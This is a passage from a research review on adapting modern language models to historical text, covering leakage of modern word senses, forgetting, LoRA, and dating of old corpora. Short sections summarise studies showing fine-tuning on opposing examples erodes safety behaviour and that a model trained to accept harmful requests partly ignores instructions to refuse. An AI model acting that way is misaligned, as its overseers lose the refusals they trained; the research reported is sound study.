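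The new models did worse on the full set of grammar tests, scoring between 0.67 and 0.72, while the adapted models scored between 0.80 and 0.84.

### Later meanings of old words

The team's dictionary test measured leakage in word senses by having models complete sentences from the *Oxford English Dictionary*. The team started with 50,400 sentences and removed any with a word that occurred fewer than twice in the training books for any period, which left 14,600. Every missing word therefore appeared in each model's training text, so only its meaning could be new.

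The adapted models leaked more than the new ones, both in raw rates and after normalising for recall. The paper charts these rates but doesn't give the values.

A second comparison suggests that size was not the only cause of the difference. Llama-3-8B has about 23 times as many parameters as the models trained from scratch, so the team also adapted a small model with the same design as those models. Its original training used 10 million tokens of general English, and it too leaked more than the models trained from scratch. The comparison is imperfect because the small adapted model had learned from more text in total.

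Individual answers help to separate leaks from reasonable guesses. One sentence called for "pound" in the sense of a place where the police keep impounded vehicles, which the dictionary dates to 1970. This was the most probable answer for the Llama adapted to 1750–1820, but it was not among the first hundred for the new model of the same period. Fittschen and colleagues call the Llama's answer a pure historical error, though the case is slightly less clear because people had long used "pound" for an enclosure for stray animals, and a capable model might have extended that older sense.

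By contrast, the adapted model's success with "silver", meaning a silver medal, is poor evidence of later knowledge. It ranked the word first, but the new model also ranked it in its top ten, probably helped by "gold" earlier in the sentence.

The phrase "the end of the line" is harder to classify. Its figurative sense dates from 1948, and the adapted model ranked "line" first. The new model for 1750–1820 ranked it 14th, although the phrase never appears in its training books. Those books do mention family lines that ended and lines of writing, which could have been enough to suggest the phrase. Fittschen and colleagues describe this as an early sign of the later phrase. They can rule out later knowledge in the new model, but nobody can tell how much of the adapted model's success came from similar inference.

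One test sentence describes pigs with a disease "which the people called cholera", a sense recorded from 1837. The new model for 1750–1820 ranked "cholera" 41st, and none of the new models for later periods ranked it in the top hundred. The earliest books used the word loosely for several illnesses. By the middle of the nineteenth century, it mostly meant a specific epidemic disease in humans, which made it a less likely name for a disease of pigs. The adapted models ranked it between 11th and 19th in every period, close to its rank of 8th in the original Llama, so a researcher tracing the word's history with only those models would have missed the change.

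### Better style without more knowledge

Underwood and colleagues included two adapted models in *Chronologic* and tested them in different ways. The first was Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They continued its pretraining on 119 books from 1875 to 1924 (14.6 million tokens), with a small number of instruction examples. They then tested it by likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities a model gives to predetermined answers.

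The table compares the results with the base version of talkie-1930. The last row shows the share of the original difference between Qwen and talkie that the extra training removed.

| | Filling gaps | Generation | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, adapted | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |
| talkie-1930, base | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Share of difference removed | 89% | 35% | −37% |

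Qwen improved most at filling gaps, probably because it became much less likely to prefer a wrong answer in modern English to the right one in old prose. On the generation questions, which depend more on who is supposed to be writing, it gained only about a third of what it needed to match talkie.

The knowledge score fell by about six of 234 questions, which could be due to chance. There was also little reason to expect a rise. The 119 books could supply only a small part of what nineteenth-century textbooks and encyclopedias contained, and none were from the first 44 years the test covers. Talkie learned from far more old text and has nearly twice as many parameters.

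These scores measure how well Qwen came to fit the period, not how much modern knowledge it lost. A model could learn to prefer the prose of 1890 without losing any of its modern knowledge. Fittschen and colleagues' test of later word senses is a more direct check for this, but no one seems to have run it on this version of Qwen.

The second model was GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI. Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned it on 340 questions and answers from 160 books, 16 for each decade from 1831 to 1930. They then asked it to write its own answers. A higher score is better in every row except the error in years.

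| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps | 65.6 | 38.9 |
| Generation | 44.0 | 53.8 |
| Knowledge | 68.9 | 62.7 |
| Date fidelity | 65.8 | 98.9 |
| Average error in years | 27.5 | 2.9 |
| Human authenticity | 11.9 | 88.4 |

The change in style is large. No other model in the test, including talkie, scored above 33 for human authenticity. Underwood and colleagues did not train their style classifiers on the 160 books, so the classifiers could not have recognised them from training. The score still deserves little weight, because fine-tuning raises it so easily.

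The changes in substance are mixed. Generation rose by 9.8 points, just below the 11 points the team treats as significant. Knowledge fell by 6.2 points, but the 95% intervals for the scores before and after tuning overlap. Gap-filling fell by too much to be noise, and lack of practice doesn't explain the drop, because the fine-tuning examples included gap-filling questions. Underwood and colleagues say only that the tuning harmed some of the model's substantive scores. The model may have learned to produce short, plausible period phrases at the expense of following the surrounding argument.

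Further training on old text raised one model's gap-filling score and lowered the other's, probably because the two were scored differently. Greater familiarity with old prose helps a model rank preset answers, but when the model has to write the missing words itself, good period style can't make up for a phrase that contradicts the next sentence.

GPT-4.1 is also unlikely to have learned the differences between ten decades of English from 340 short examples. It probably knew most of them from its original training, and the examples made it use that knowledge more reliably. GPT-5.4's score of 94.2 for date fidelity without any fine-tuning supports this interpretation. If so, the fine-tuned model's prose is convincing only because what the modern model had learned survived.

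### Earlier attempts with OLMo and BERT

Both of these projects used very little period text compared with the original training text. Other researchers have changed more of the model or used much more old text. In *Temporal Adaptation Techniques in Diachronic Language Modelling*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Dvorkina (2025) retrained all the parameters of OLMo 1B, an open billion-parameter model. She used about 27 million words of British and Irish writing from 1710 to 1920.

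Adaptation lowered the model's perplexity on unseen books from 19.41 to 17.52, or by about 0.15 bits per token. Larger versions of OLMo had much lower perplexity without adaptation, at 13.85 with 7 billion parameters and 10.67 with 13 billion. Low perplexity on old books is therefore weak evidence that a model represents a past era. The larger models may also have memorised parts of the test, which included widely available works such as *The Vicar of Wakefield* and Darwin's *The Voyage of the Beagle*.

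Dvorkina also tried telling the model when each text was written. In one version, every training passage began with a sentence such as "This text was written in the year 1776." These labels did not improve the results. When she gave false years during testing, perplexity rose only from 17.537 to 17.543, so the model had learned almost nothing from the dates.

Separate models for separate periods worked better. Dvorkina divided the texts into three periods of 70 years and adapted a copy of OLMo 1B to each. Perplexity was between 16.4 and 17.2 when the model and the text came from the same period, and between 17.3 and 20.4 when they did not. The gap was larger for OLMo 7B, with perplexity of 11.8 to 12.3 for matching periods and 13.6 to 15.9 for the others.

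All of Dvorkina's models favoured their own period, including those trained on the latest periods, whereas Fittschen and colleagues' Llama models for later periods hardly did. This may be because Dvorkina retrained every parameter, though the texts and the lengths of the periods also differed. She did not test for later word senses, so her models could have adapted to old prose without losing modern meanings.

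Researchers were further training general models on old text before today's chatbots existed. *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better* (2022) gives the usual reason: researchers can fine-tune a general model trained on Wikipedia instead of building a historical one from scratch. Much of the early work used BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words.

Coll Ardanuy, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Living Machines*, studied how nineteenth-century writers described machines as if they were alive. They trained BERT further on British Library books in four stages, beginning with books from before 1850 and ending with books from the 1890s. The first three stages used about 1.3 billion words each and the last about 940 million. Even the last was nearly a hundred times the size of one of Fittschen and colleagues' periods.

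The most probable answers changed in plausible ways. For the sentence "They were told that the ___ stopped working", the top answers were "man" and "prisoners" in the version trained on books from before 1850, and "mercury", "machinery" and "machine" in the version for the 1890s. The team admits picking this example because it was striking.

Another sentence describes sewing machines standing near a wall. With "machines" removed, unadapted BERT's first prediction was "machines", while the pre-1850 version ranked "girls", "women", "men", "boys" and "children" above "machines", which came sixth. Inventors had built sewing machines before 1850, so the sixth-place prediction could come from either the original BERT or the old books.

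Further training on more than a billion words of old text did not clearly improve BERT's performance on the team's task, which was to decide whether a sentence presented a machine as living. The unadapted version had an F-score of 0.768. Matching each sentence to the BERT version for its period gave 0.766, and using the pre-1850 version throughout gave 0.786. The differences were not statistically significant. However, this kind of judgment may not depend much on period language.

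One result closer to attitudes comes from sentences that denied a machine human qualities. When the team removed the word for the machine, the pre-1850 version's likely replacements included "slave" and "savage". Coll Ardanuy and colleagues connect this with nineteenth-century writing that treated enslaved and colonised people as less than fully human. They do not list unadapted BERT's predictions for the same sentences, so the result doesn't show how much the old books changed the model's output.

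### How much old text would be enough?

Training on more period text should leave less of the modern model intact, but these studies do not show how quickly. Qwen 2.5 7B had learned from trillions of tokens before its adaptation, so the 14.6 million tokens of old books used to adapt it were less than 0.001% of its original training text. TypewriterLM, the vintage model that Luo and colleagues built, was trained on about 3,700 times as much period text, and talkie on almost 18,000 times as much.

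The small model in Fittschen and colleagues' extra test was trained on 10 million tokens of its original text and then on 10 million tokens of period text. It still leaked more than the models trained from scratch. This doesn't show that an equal amount of period text is always too little, because the original training went through its text eight times and DoRA then kept most of the resulting parameters fixed. Continued pretraining that changes every parameter could remove more of what the model first learned.

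Repeating the same books is a poor substitute for finding more. Dvorkina compared separate training runs with different numbers of passes through the books. Perplexity on held-out books was 19.2 after one pass and 14.8 after two, then stayed almost level in runs of up to seven. She also changed other training settings between runs, so the number of passes was not the only difference. But the runs of four or more passes did no better than the run of three, while perplexity on the training books was below 4. This large gap suggests the model had memorised much of its training text.

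*HistBERT* (Qiu and Xu, 2022) came closer to testing the effect of quantity. Qiu and Xu trained three versions of BERT further on American texts. They trained one for 10,000 steps, using only documents containing the word "coach". They trained the other two for 200,000 steps each, one on texts from the 1910s to the 1950s and the other on texts from the 1910s to the 2000s.

They then checked whether each version agreed with people about how similar a word's meaning was in two sentences. For example, "virus" appears in a 1910s sentence about cancer and a 1990s sentence about computer software. Unadapted BERT's scores correlated significantly with human judgments for 10 of 16 words, compared with 12, 11 and 12 for the three adapted versions. For "virus", the adapted version with the least training had the highest correlation, at 0.56, compared with 0.42 and 0.47 for the other two.

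So there is little sign that more training helped. But the versions differed in period and choice of documents as well as in the amount of text, and the largest collection included plenty of modern English. Qiu and Xu wanted a model that could follow changes in meaning across the whole century, so they had no reason to test whether it had lost recent meanings.

In a proper test, researchers would train copies of one modern model on increasing amounts of text from a single period, perhaps from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. They would then check every copy for later events and word senses as well as style. None of the studies described here did this.

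Some modern influence would remain even with unlimited period text. Adapted models usually keep their modern tokenizer, the program that divides text into the tokens a model works with, because their parameters depend on its list of tokens. Grigorian and Yaghoobian point out that a tokenizer designed for present-day English breaks the old spelling "connexion" into "con", "nex" and "ion". They built a new tokenizer from old text, and so did Luo and colleagues. Coll Ardanuy and colleagues kept BERT's tokenizer to make their four versions easy to compare. None of these teams measured how much difference a modern tokenizer makes, and it may be slight.

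Better experiments would still not produce a single percentage for how much of the modern model survives, because the result depends on the kind of question. Training on the same 14.6 million tokens removed 89% of the difference between Qwen and talkie on one kind of question and 35% on another, and increased it on a third. These figures would also change with a different vintage model as the standard, or with an adaptation method that changes more of the parameters. Researchers therefore need a measurement that matches their subject. A linguist studying the history of the word "cholera", for example, needs the leakage rate for word senses, and would learn little about it from a date fidelity score of 98.9.

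## Why earlier training persists

At least three things could explain why later word senses and other modern knowledge survive further training on old books. The further training may hide stored knowledge without erasing it, the old books may contain nothing on the subject of a question, and a question's modern wording may lead the model to answer in a modern voice. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on invented facts, programming and safety training, so applying it to historical models takes some inference.

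### Hidden knowledge and erased knowledge

Most researchers who study forgetting in language models want to prevent it, whereas the builder of an adapted historical model wants as much of it as possible. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that when a model does worse on old tasks after further training, it has often kept the knowledge and lost only the ability to apply it to those tasks. Brief training on a few old examples can then restore its performance.

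In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that a model can partly recover forgotten facts without seeing them again. They trained a model on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B, until it could recall every fact. Then they trained it only on new people, whose biographies overlapped with those of group B. Recall of group A collapsed early, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. Group A never reappeared in the training text, so the model must have kept those facts throughout the collapse. When the new biographies overlapped with both groups, recall of both fell slowly and steadily.

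A simplified model explains the difference. Each fact has a *key*, a list of numbers representing its subject. Part of the key is common to all facts and part is specific to one. As the model learns n new facts, its internal representation h of an old fact a changes at the rate

dhₐ/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · kₐ) δ_b

Here kₐ and k_b are the keys of the old fact and a new fact b, and their product measures how similar they are. δ_b is the direction in which the error on the new fact grows. If the keys are very similar and the errors point in the same direction, all the old facts move together. The new kind of answer then becomes more probable everywhere and hides the old answers, but the old facts keep their positions relative to one another.

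Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this common shift becomes a hindrance, and training largely reverses it. This reversal depends on a standard component that rescales the representations. But small changes specific to each fact build up and cause a lasting loss. When Palit and colleagues removed the common shift from their trained model, the collapse disappeared. In a larger pretrained language model, removing one direction from each parameter update restored old facts.

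They did not test period text, but their explanation suggests that training on passages from the 1880s, which share a style, could push all of a model's answers in one direction and hide its modern voice without erasing it. That would fit the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in *Chronologic*, whose style changed almost completely after 340 examples. Training should be more likely to erode modern facts that directly contradict the old books, such as the cause of beri-beri. Hidden facts may not return by themselves, however. In the pretrained model, recall recovered only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers, and the subject of an old book usually gives many clues to its contents.

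### How much of the model training can change

The method of adaptation also affects how much a model forgets. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each large table of parameters W fixed and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

W_adapted = W + γAB

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the *rank* is 16, then A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows. Training changes 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.8% as many. The factor γ sets the size of the change. Fittschen and colleagues used DoRA, a variant of LoRA, on Llama, also with a rank of 16.

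In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on 20 billion tokens of Python code, 2,000 times as much text as Fittschen and colleagues had for each period. The model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems when all its parameters were trained, and 22.4% when it was trained with LoRA at a rank of 256. On three tests of common sense and school science, the fully trained model averaged 54.5% and the LoRA model 61.7%. Random guessing would give about 33%, so even the fully trained model kept much of its general knowledge.

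Training on mathematical web pages caused less forgetting than training on code, and the two methods differed little (61.3% for full training and 61.6% for LoRA). Biderman and colleagues note that these pages consist mostly of English sentences. Old books do too, so training on them may make a modern model forget less than training on the same amount of code would.

LoRA does not always preserve more of a model's earlier training than full fine-tuning does. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but that it could forget more when the training steps were large. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found a substantial loss with ordinary LoRA, which a penalty on changing important parameters reduced by about four percentage points. These results are all test scores, which can fall even when the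 knowledge is still in the model but no longer shows in its answers. A lower score on modern questions after retraining every parameter on old books therefore doesn't prove that the modern answers are gone.

### Drifting back toward pretraining

Training after the adaptation could also undo some of it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining because pretraining uses so much more text than any later stage. They compare a model's training datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one, and a small dataset is like a weak spring:

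F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ

|Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, and ΔKLᵢ is the change in the distance between the model's probabilities and those of the dataset. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times larger than the adaptation text, a disturbance F should move the model 1,000 times further from the adaptation text.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss, meaning a better fit, in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were clear, such as 0.159 against 0.202, and others were negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

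In another experiment, researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, such as giving safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour lost that behaviour faster at first, and then the decline levelled off. This effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

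These results show that training on opposing examples easily reverses fine-tuned behaviour, but not that a model drifts back without them. They matter for historical models because a model adapted to old books may go through chat training afterwards. If the theory holds, a few thousand question-and-answer pairs in modern English would damage what the model learned from old books much more than what it learned from the web. Builders could reduce the risk by writing the pairs from period sources, as the makers of talkie-1930 did.

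### Subjects missing from the old books

Some modern answers may survive because the period text contains no alternative to them. In Palit and colleagues' equation, a new fact affects an old one in proportion to how similar their keys are, so answers on a subject unlike anything in the old books would change by little more than the common shift. For example, someone might ask a model adapted to 1850 whether a surgeon needs a patient's written consent. Surgical manuals of the time describe operations but probably contain little on that question. Training on them could make the answer's vocabulary Victorian without changing the modern opinion it expresses.

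Fittschen and colleagues' word tests only partly support this explanation. A gap in coverage could explain why the adapted Llama kept the modern sense of "pound", but not the result for "cholera", which appeared in its looser sense in the old books. Ten million tokens may have been too few to change the model's usage even where the books contained relevant examples.

Gaps are probably a bigger problem for attitudes than for facts. Writers argue for disputed opinions and seldom spell out the ones everyone around them shares. A novel may never state that servants should stand while their employers sit, even though every scene follows the rule. A model can learn such a rule from scenes, but it needs many scenes to do so, and it may not apply the rule when a user asks directly for an opinion.

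Training can also fail to carry over from one kind of prompt to another. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, taught two modern models four habits, including mentioning goblins and agreeing with a user's wrong answers. They taught each habit under 15 different standing instructions, which produced 120 fine-tuned models, and then tested whether the habit appeared under other instructions. Their measure was

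narrowness = rate under the training instruction − average rate under other instructions

A goblin habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while some more unusual instructions kept it contained. The further an instruction moved the model's internal activity from its default state before fine-tuning, the narrower the later habit tended to be, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

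A further experiment suggests that the distance is one cause of the narrowness. The team first trained Qwen to respond under a "playful" instruction as it did with no instruction. When they then taught it to agree with wrong answers under the playful instruction, the habit's narrowness was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the earlier training.

Training on examples that all begin "You are a writer in 1880" might produce a period voice that appears mainly when that instruction is present. An instruction also doesn't reliably override a model's default. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen to accept harmful requests and then told it to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2%, although the original model had accepted none. A modern outlook could similarly persist despite an instruction to be Victorian.

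### How a modern question brings back a modern voice

The wording of a question is also evidence about who is likely to answer it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that models learn during pretraining to infer hidden properties of a document, because doing so helps to predict its next words, and that they treat a prompt the same way. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) writes the idea as

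p(answer | prompt) = ∫ p(answer | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

A "concept" here is any hidden property that helps with the prediction. In a historical model, it could be the era of the speaker.

The following toy example uses invented numbers. Suppose that after adaptation the odds of a modern voice to a period voice are 1 to 9, and that a user's question is 20 times likelier to occur in modern text than in period text. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives

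(1/9) × 20 = 20/9

The chance of a modern voice is now 20/29, or about 69%. Suppose also that 90% of answers in the modern voice support equality in marriage, compared with 20% in the period voice. The table shows the result for four wordings of the question.

| Wording of the question | Times likelier in modern text | Odds, modern to period | Chance of a modern voice | Answers supporting equality |
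|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.1 | 1 to 90 | 1% | 21% |
| Neutral | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 27% |
| Slightly modern | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% | 38% |
| Clearly modern | 20 | 20 to 9 | 69% | 68% |

The model's parameters are the same in every row. A researcher who tested it only with neutral questions would conclude that it had mostly adopted the period's views, while a user who asked about "gender roles" would mostly get modern ones. Adaptation would have to lower the starting odds of a modern voice to 1 to 180 to keep the chance of one at 10% for the clearly modern question.

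Xie and colleagues tested their theory on a small artificial dataset, and real models may not switch so cleanly between two voices. In Cuscito and colleagues' test, though, the word "wilt" led a modern model to produce "thou", which is a simple example of the effect.

One result counts against the theory, at least for some chat models. In 2025, Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-4o twenty period passages, which should have been overwhelming evidence of a period voice, but its prose stayed modern. Chat training may have fixed the model's default voice too firmly for the prompt to change it.

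A direct test would ask an adapted model and a vintage model the same questions in both modern and period wording. Modern wording might confuse the vintage model, but it could not bring back a modern voice that the model had never learned. If the change in wording shifted the adapted model's opinions more than the vintage model's, that would suggest that modern wording brings back the voice the adapted model learned in earlier training.

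### Leaving text out from the start

If later training mostly hides what a model has learned, leaving the text out of pretraining should work much better than trying to remove the knowledge afterward. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with a hazardous subject in biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filters that removed documents on the subject. The stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set without harming the models' unrelated abilities.

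The team then trained the filtered models on text about the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after pretraining. Earlier suppression methods typically fail within a few hundred steps. However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it.

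A vintage model resembles the filtered models, and an adapted model resembles those with suppressed knowledge. The comparison favours training from scratch, but a subject is easier to filter out than an outlook. O'Brien and colleagues started with a list of technical terms, but no such list would identify every document with a modern view of marriage, so builders of vintage models must rely on dates instead. Their models could also pick up a modern idea from a question that explains it.

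The same method could reveal what an adapted historical model has retained from its earlier training. Researchers could train an adapted model and a vintage model on a few modern documents, then ask both about later events that the documents do not mention. If the adapted model's answers improved much faster than the vintage model's, it had probably retained knowledge of those events. Researchers could test for modern opinions in the same way, by training both models on modern views about one subject and asking about other subjects.

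### Old bird names and a nineteenth-century voice

The strongest evidence that modern answers need not persist comes from *Weird Generalization* (Betley et al., 2025). Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name bird species with now-obsolete terms from John James Audubon's *The Birds of America*, completed in 1838. The training examples were only about birds, but the model afterwards often answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it named the electric telegraph as an important recent invention and said that the United States had 38 states.

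If the original model simply filled every gap in the new training text, it should have kept its modern answers about inventions and states. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that training it on an answer makes it more like the characters who would give that answer. A character who uses obsolete bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century, and would also have nineteenth-century views on other subjects. The toy example uses the same reasoning, but here the evidence changes the model's parameters and so affects every later conversation.

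Later training may mainly select among characters the pretrained model could already imitate. In support of this idea, Marks and colleagues cite findings that a pretrained model's internal features usually represent similar concepts after later training. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the idea explains.

An experiment with more recent dates also shows that fine-tuning can change which year a model's answers reflect. For *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions whose answers changed repeatedly between 2000 and 2023, and fine-tuned Llama 2 on the answers for a single year. Neither the training examples nor the test questions mentioned a date. Training on answers from 2022 raised the model's score for that year by up to 62%, and training on answers from 2010 raised its score for 2010 to as much as 2.8 times the original.

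The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, so the model could not have learned the test answers during fine-tuning and must have used answers it had already stored. This is good evidence that a small amount of training can change which era's facts a model uses, but a model can give the answer for 2010 without losing the one for 2022.

The bird experiment raises a harder question, which is whether the new voice came from books of the nineteenth century or from later writing about it. The bird names contain no information about telegraphs or states, so everything else in the new voice came from the original training. The number of states does not reveal which source the model used. The United States had 38 states from 1876 to 1889, and the figure appears both in almanacs of the time and in modern reference books. In 1838 there were only 26, so the model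 seems to have adopted a general idea of the nineteenth century instead of the date of Audubon's book. (The answer need not be an error, since some of the old names could have remained in use for decades.)

The difference between old books and later accounts of them matters more for attitudes. A model that has moved to "the nineteenth century" might condemn women's education more uniformly than writers of the time did, just as its strongest successors exaggerate the piety of Victorian women. Its answers would then differ from a modern model's default opinions but still misrepresent the period's. To tell which source a model is drawing on, researchers would need questions on which the two disagree.

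## Why models trained only on old text still leak

Vintage models such as talkie-1930, TypewriterLM and Lüshi-1840 are meant to learn only from old text, but all three learned from some text written after their cutoffs. Much of it came from books with wrong dates or modern notes. Developers can introduce more when they use modern AI models to transcribe pages or to teach a vintage model to chat. A few misdated books mostly leak facts, whereas chat training can change how a model answers every question, including questions of opinion.

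### Wrong dates and later additions

A modern document can end up in a historical collection because its catalogue record gives the wrong date, and an old book can carry a later introduction or footnotes. To catch both, Levine and colleagues built a classifier that looks for anachronistic n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words. "United Nations", for example, should be very rare in text from before the 1940s. The classifier scored whole documents, and the team used the scores to filter talkie's training text.

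Some later documents still got through. The team's example of this failure is talkie's answer about Roosevelt and the New Deal laws. A caption attributes the answer to the released 13-billion-parameter model, while the main text attributes it to an earlier 7-billion-parameter model. The released model leaks in either case, because it has also learned some details of the Second World War.

The documents responsible are not named, so the reason for the failure is uncertain. Scoring whole documents is one likely weakness. A modern footnote adds only a few telltale phrases to a 500-page book, so it may barely change the book's score, and discarding the book to remove the footnote would waste scarce period text.

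Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to probable sources. Almost 98% of its training text comes from Institutional Books, a collection of scanned volumes from Harvard's library. The team removed library stamps, donor notes, web addresses and publishers' details, because models learn to reproduce them. TimeCapsuleLLM, for instance, sometimes produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

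None of this cleaning corrects a wrong date. The team filtered the collection by each item's primary date, which is the year of printing for an ordinary book but may be the year the series began for a journal or other series. A volume printed in the 1960s could therefore pass a 1913 filter if its series began early enough.

This seems to have happened with the Journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. An early version of TypewriterLM correctly explained that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation. The team then found that the training text included a passage from a volume of the Journal that names both this act and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The final version no longer gives quite the same answer.

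The source is less certain in the other case, where TypewriterLM was asked when the Republic of Czecho-Slovakia was founded and answered 27 November 1918. The probable source is a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882, but its passage gives 18 October. The model may have garbled the date or learned of the event somewhere else. The team has found no source for the model's knowledge of the International Labour Organization, so misdated series may not explain every leak.

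Göttlich and colleagues were more cautious about dates for Ranke-4B, as one of them explained in an online discussion in December 2025. They dropped documents whose source gave an uncertain publication date, and used the latest date when several were possible. During training, they also checked that the model was learning facts from before its cutoff but not from after it.

The latest-date rule is safe but can discard usable old text. It could date a long series by its last volume, which would remove the House Journal for 1789 to 1913 along with the modern volumes. Dating each volume separately would keep more text, but someone has to find those dates, and Luo and colleagues have left such finer filtering for future work.

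### Dating Chinese books that carry no dates

Liu had a harder task, because the open collections of classical Chinese give only a title and at most a dynasty for each book. The first version of the training text used a rule that assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. But some dynasty names are also surnames, so the rule assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557.

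The rule also missed most books from China's Qing dynasty (1644–1912), so Qing books made up only about 1.5% of the training text. Liu had aimed for a cutoff of 1840, but the collection effectively ended at 1644, and it still contained twentieth-century material. The name of the 1875–1908 reign occurred 2,633 times, and the modern term for a publishing house 268 times. A search for eight late terms flagged 327 of the 11,980 files, and 22 of these contained so many of them that the whole work was probably late.

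When given "fire-wheel carriage", a nineteenth-century term for a train, the model trained on this text continued with "what is now called a train". The final Lüshi-1840 instead continued with an explanation that the carriage got its name from the force of fire.

To build the final collection, Liu started again with 14,934 books:

1. Keep the main Buddhist and Daoist canons, which contain 5,291 texts, without dating each one.
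2. Give Claude Sonnet 5.5, a modern language model, the title, catalogue category, length and first 160 characters of every other book. Keep a book only if the model labels it as written before 1840, rather than as a later work, a modern critical edition or impossible to date.
3. Drop a book that passed step 2 if it names late reigns at least five times, cites modern scholars at least three times, or would lose 1,000 or more paragraphs in step 4.
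4. Delete any remaining paragraph that contains a late reign name, a publisher's name, a year in the Western calendar or signs of a modern editor.
5. Remove duplicates by dropping a book if at least 70% of its sampled clauses also appear in a larger one.

Step 2 rejected 1,234 books, 825 of them because the model could not date them. Step 3 removed another 50. Step 4 deleted only 0.16% of the characters, from 797 books. Working by paragraph let Liu remove a modern preface and keep the old text that followed. Step 5 removed 1,388 books, which left 12,262.

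Using a modern model in step 2 is less risky than it may appear, because the model supplied only labels and none of its writing entered the training text. It could still label a book wrongly, and in six of the 33 batches it assigned labels by category instead of title by title.

Liu then checked the results in three ways. Liu searched for the terms that the rules delete and found almost none left, but this only confirms that the rules ran. Liu also manually checked 150 books labelled as early and found one probable error and one doubtful case. Liu added step 3 in response, so the sample does not measure the error rate of the finished collection.

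The third check was the most informative because it searched for signs of late text that the rules did not use. It found:

- 14 dates between 1841 and 1850, in 11 books. The rules had missed them because their list of late reigns started with the one that began in 1851.
- At least four whole books that appear to date from after 1840, with about 0.05% of the characters.
- 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a single medical classic.
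- 15 notes by Japanese copyists and editors, dated 1841 to 1928. Most were in a Buddhist canon that step 1 had kept whole.

Liu therefore describes the training text as "selected and cleaned for" an 1840 cutoff, but does not claim it is free of later writing. Text added by later editors is a common problem in such collections. Liu reports that the maker of another Chinese model, with an intended cutoff of 1424, later found eighteenth-century editorial material in 19% of its training documents.

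Every page of Lüshi-1840's training text has some modern influence. Twentieth-century editors added the punctuation and paragraph breaks, and a program converted the characters from simplified to traditional forms, with some errors. Punctuation matters more than in English because classical Chinese books often had little or none, and an editor who decides where a sentence ends may also decide what it means.

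The known late books are too few to give the model a twentieth-century outlook, but they could still affect its answers on a narrow subject. For example, a researcher who asked about that medical classic might get the opinion of its 1924 editor.

### Modern facts from transcription

Most old text exists only on paper, so software must convert images of pages into text. Conventional programs recognise the shapes of letters and make many mistakes. In a sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* printed by Levine and colleagues, stray symbols and broken words interrupt nearly every line. Models trained on such text achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleanup rules raised this to about 70%.

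Newer programs use language models that can read images, and they are more accurate. But Levine and colleagues found that these models tend to insert modern facts into the old text, though they give no examples or error rate. This is probably because the models predict text as well as recognise it, so they fill an illegible patch with whatever their modern training makes most probable.

These insertions are particularly hard to catch. The book is old and its catalogue date is correct, so checking dates would not reveal a problem. The inserted words also fit the sentence, unlike the garbled words that conventional software produces. A filter for anachronistic phrases might find the name of a later war, but it would miss a modern explanation of a disease written in ordinary words.

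Levine and colleagues are developing their own transcription system for historical text and plan to retranscribe all of talkie's sources with it. Luo and colleagues instead filtered existing transcriptions, keeping only Harvard books with transcription scores above 92 and removing paragraphs of fewer than 100 characters. Filtering loses some old text but avoids introducing modern facts.

### Chat training with modern help

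Chat training needs thousands of example conversations, and old books contain few that resemble a user talking to a chatbot.

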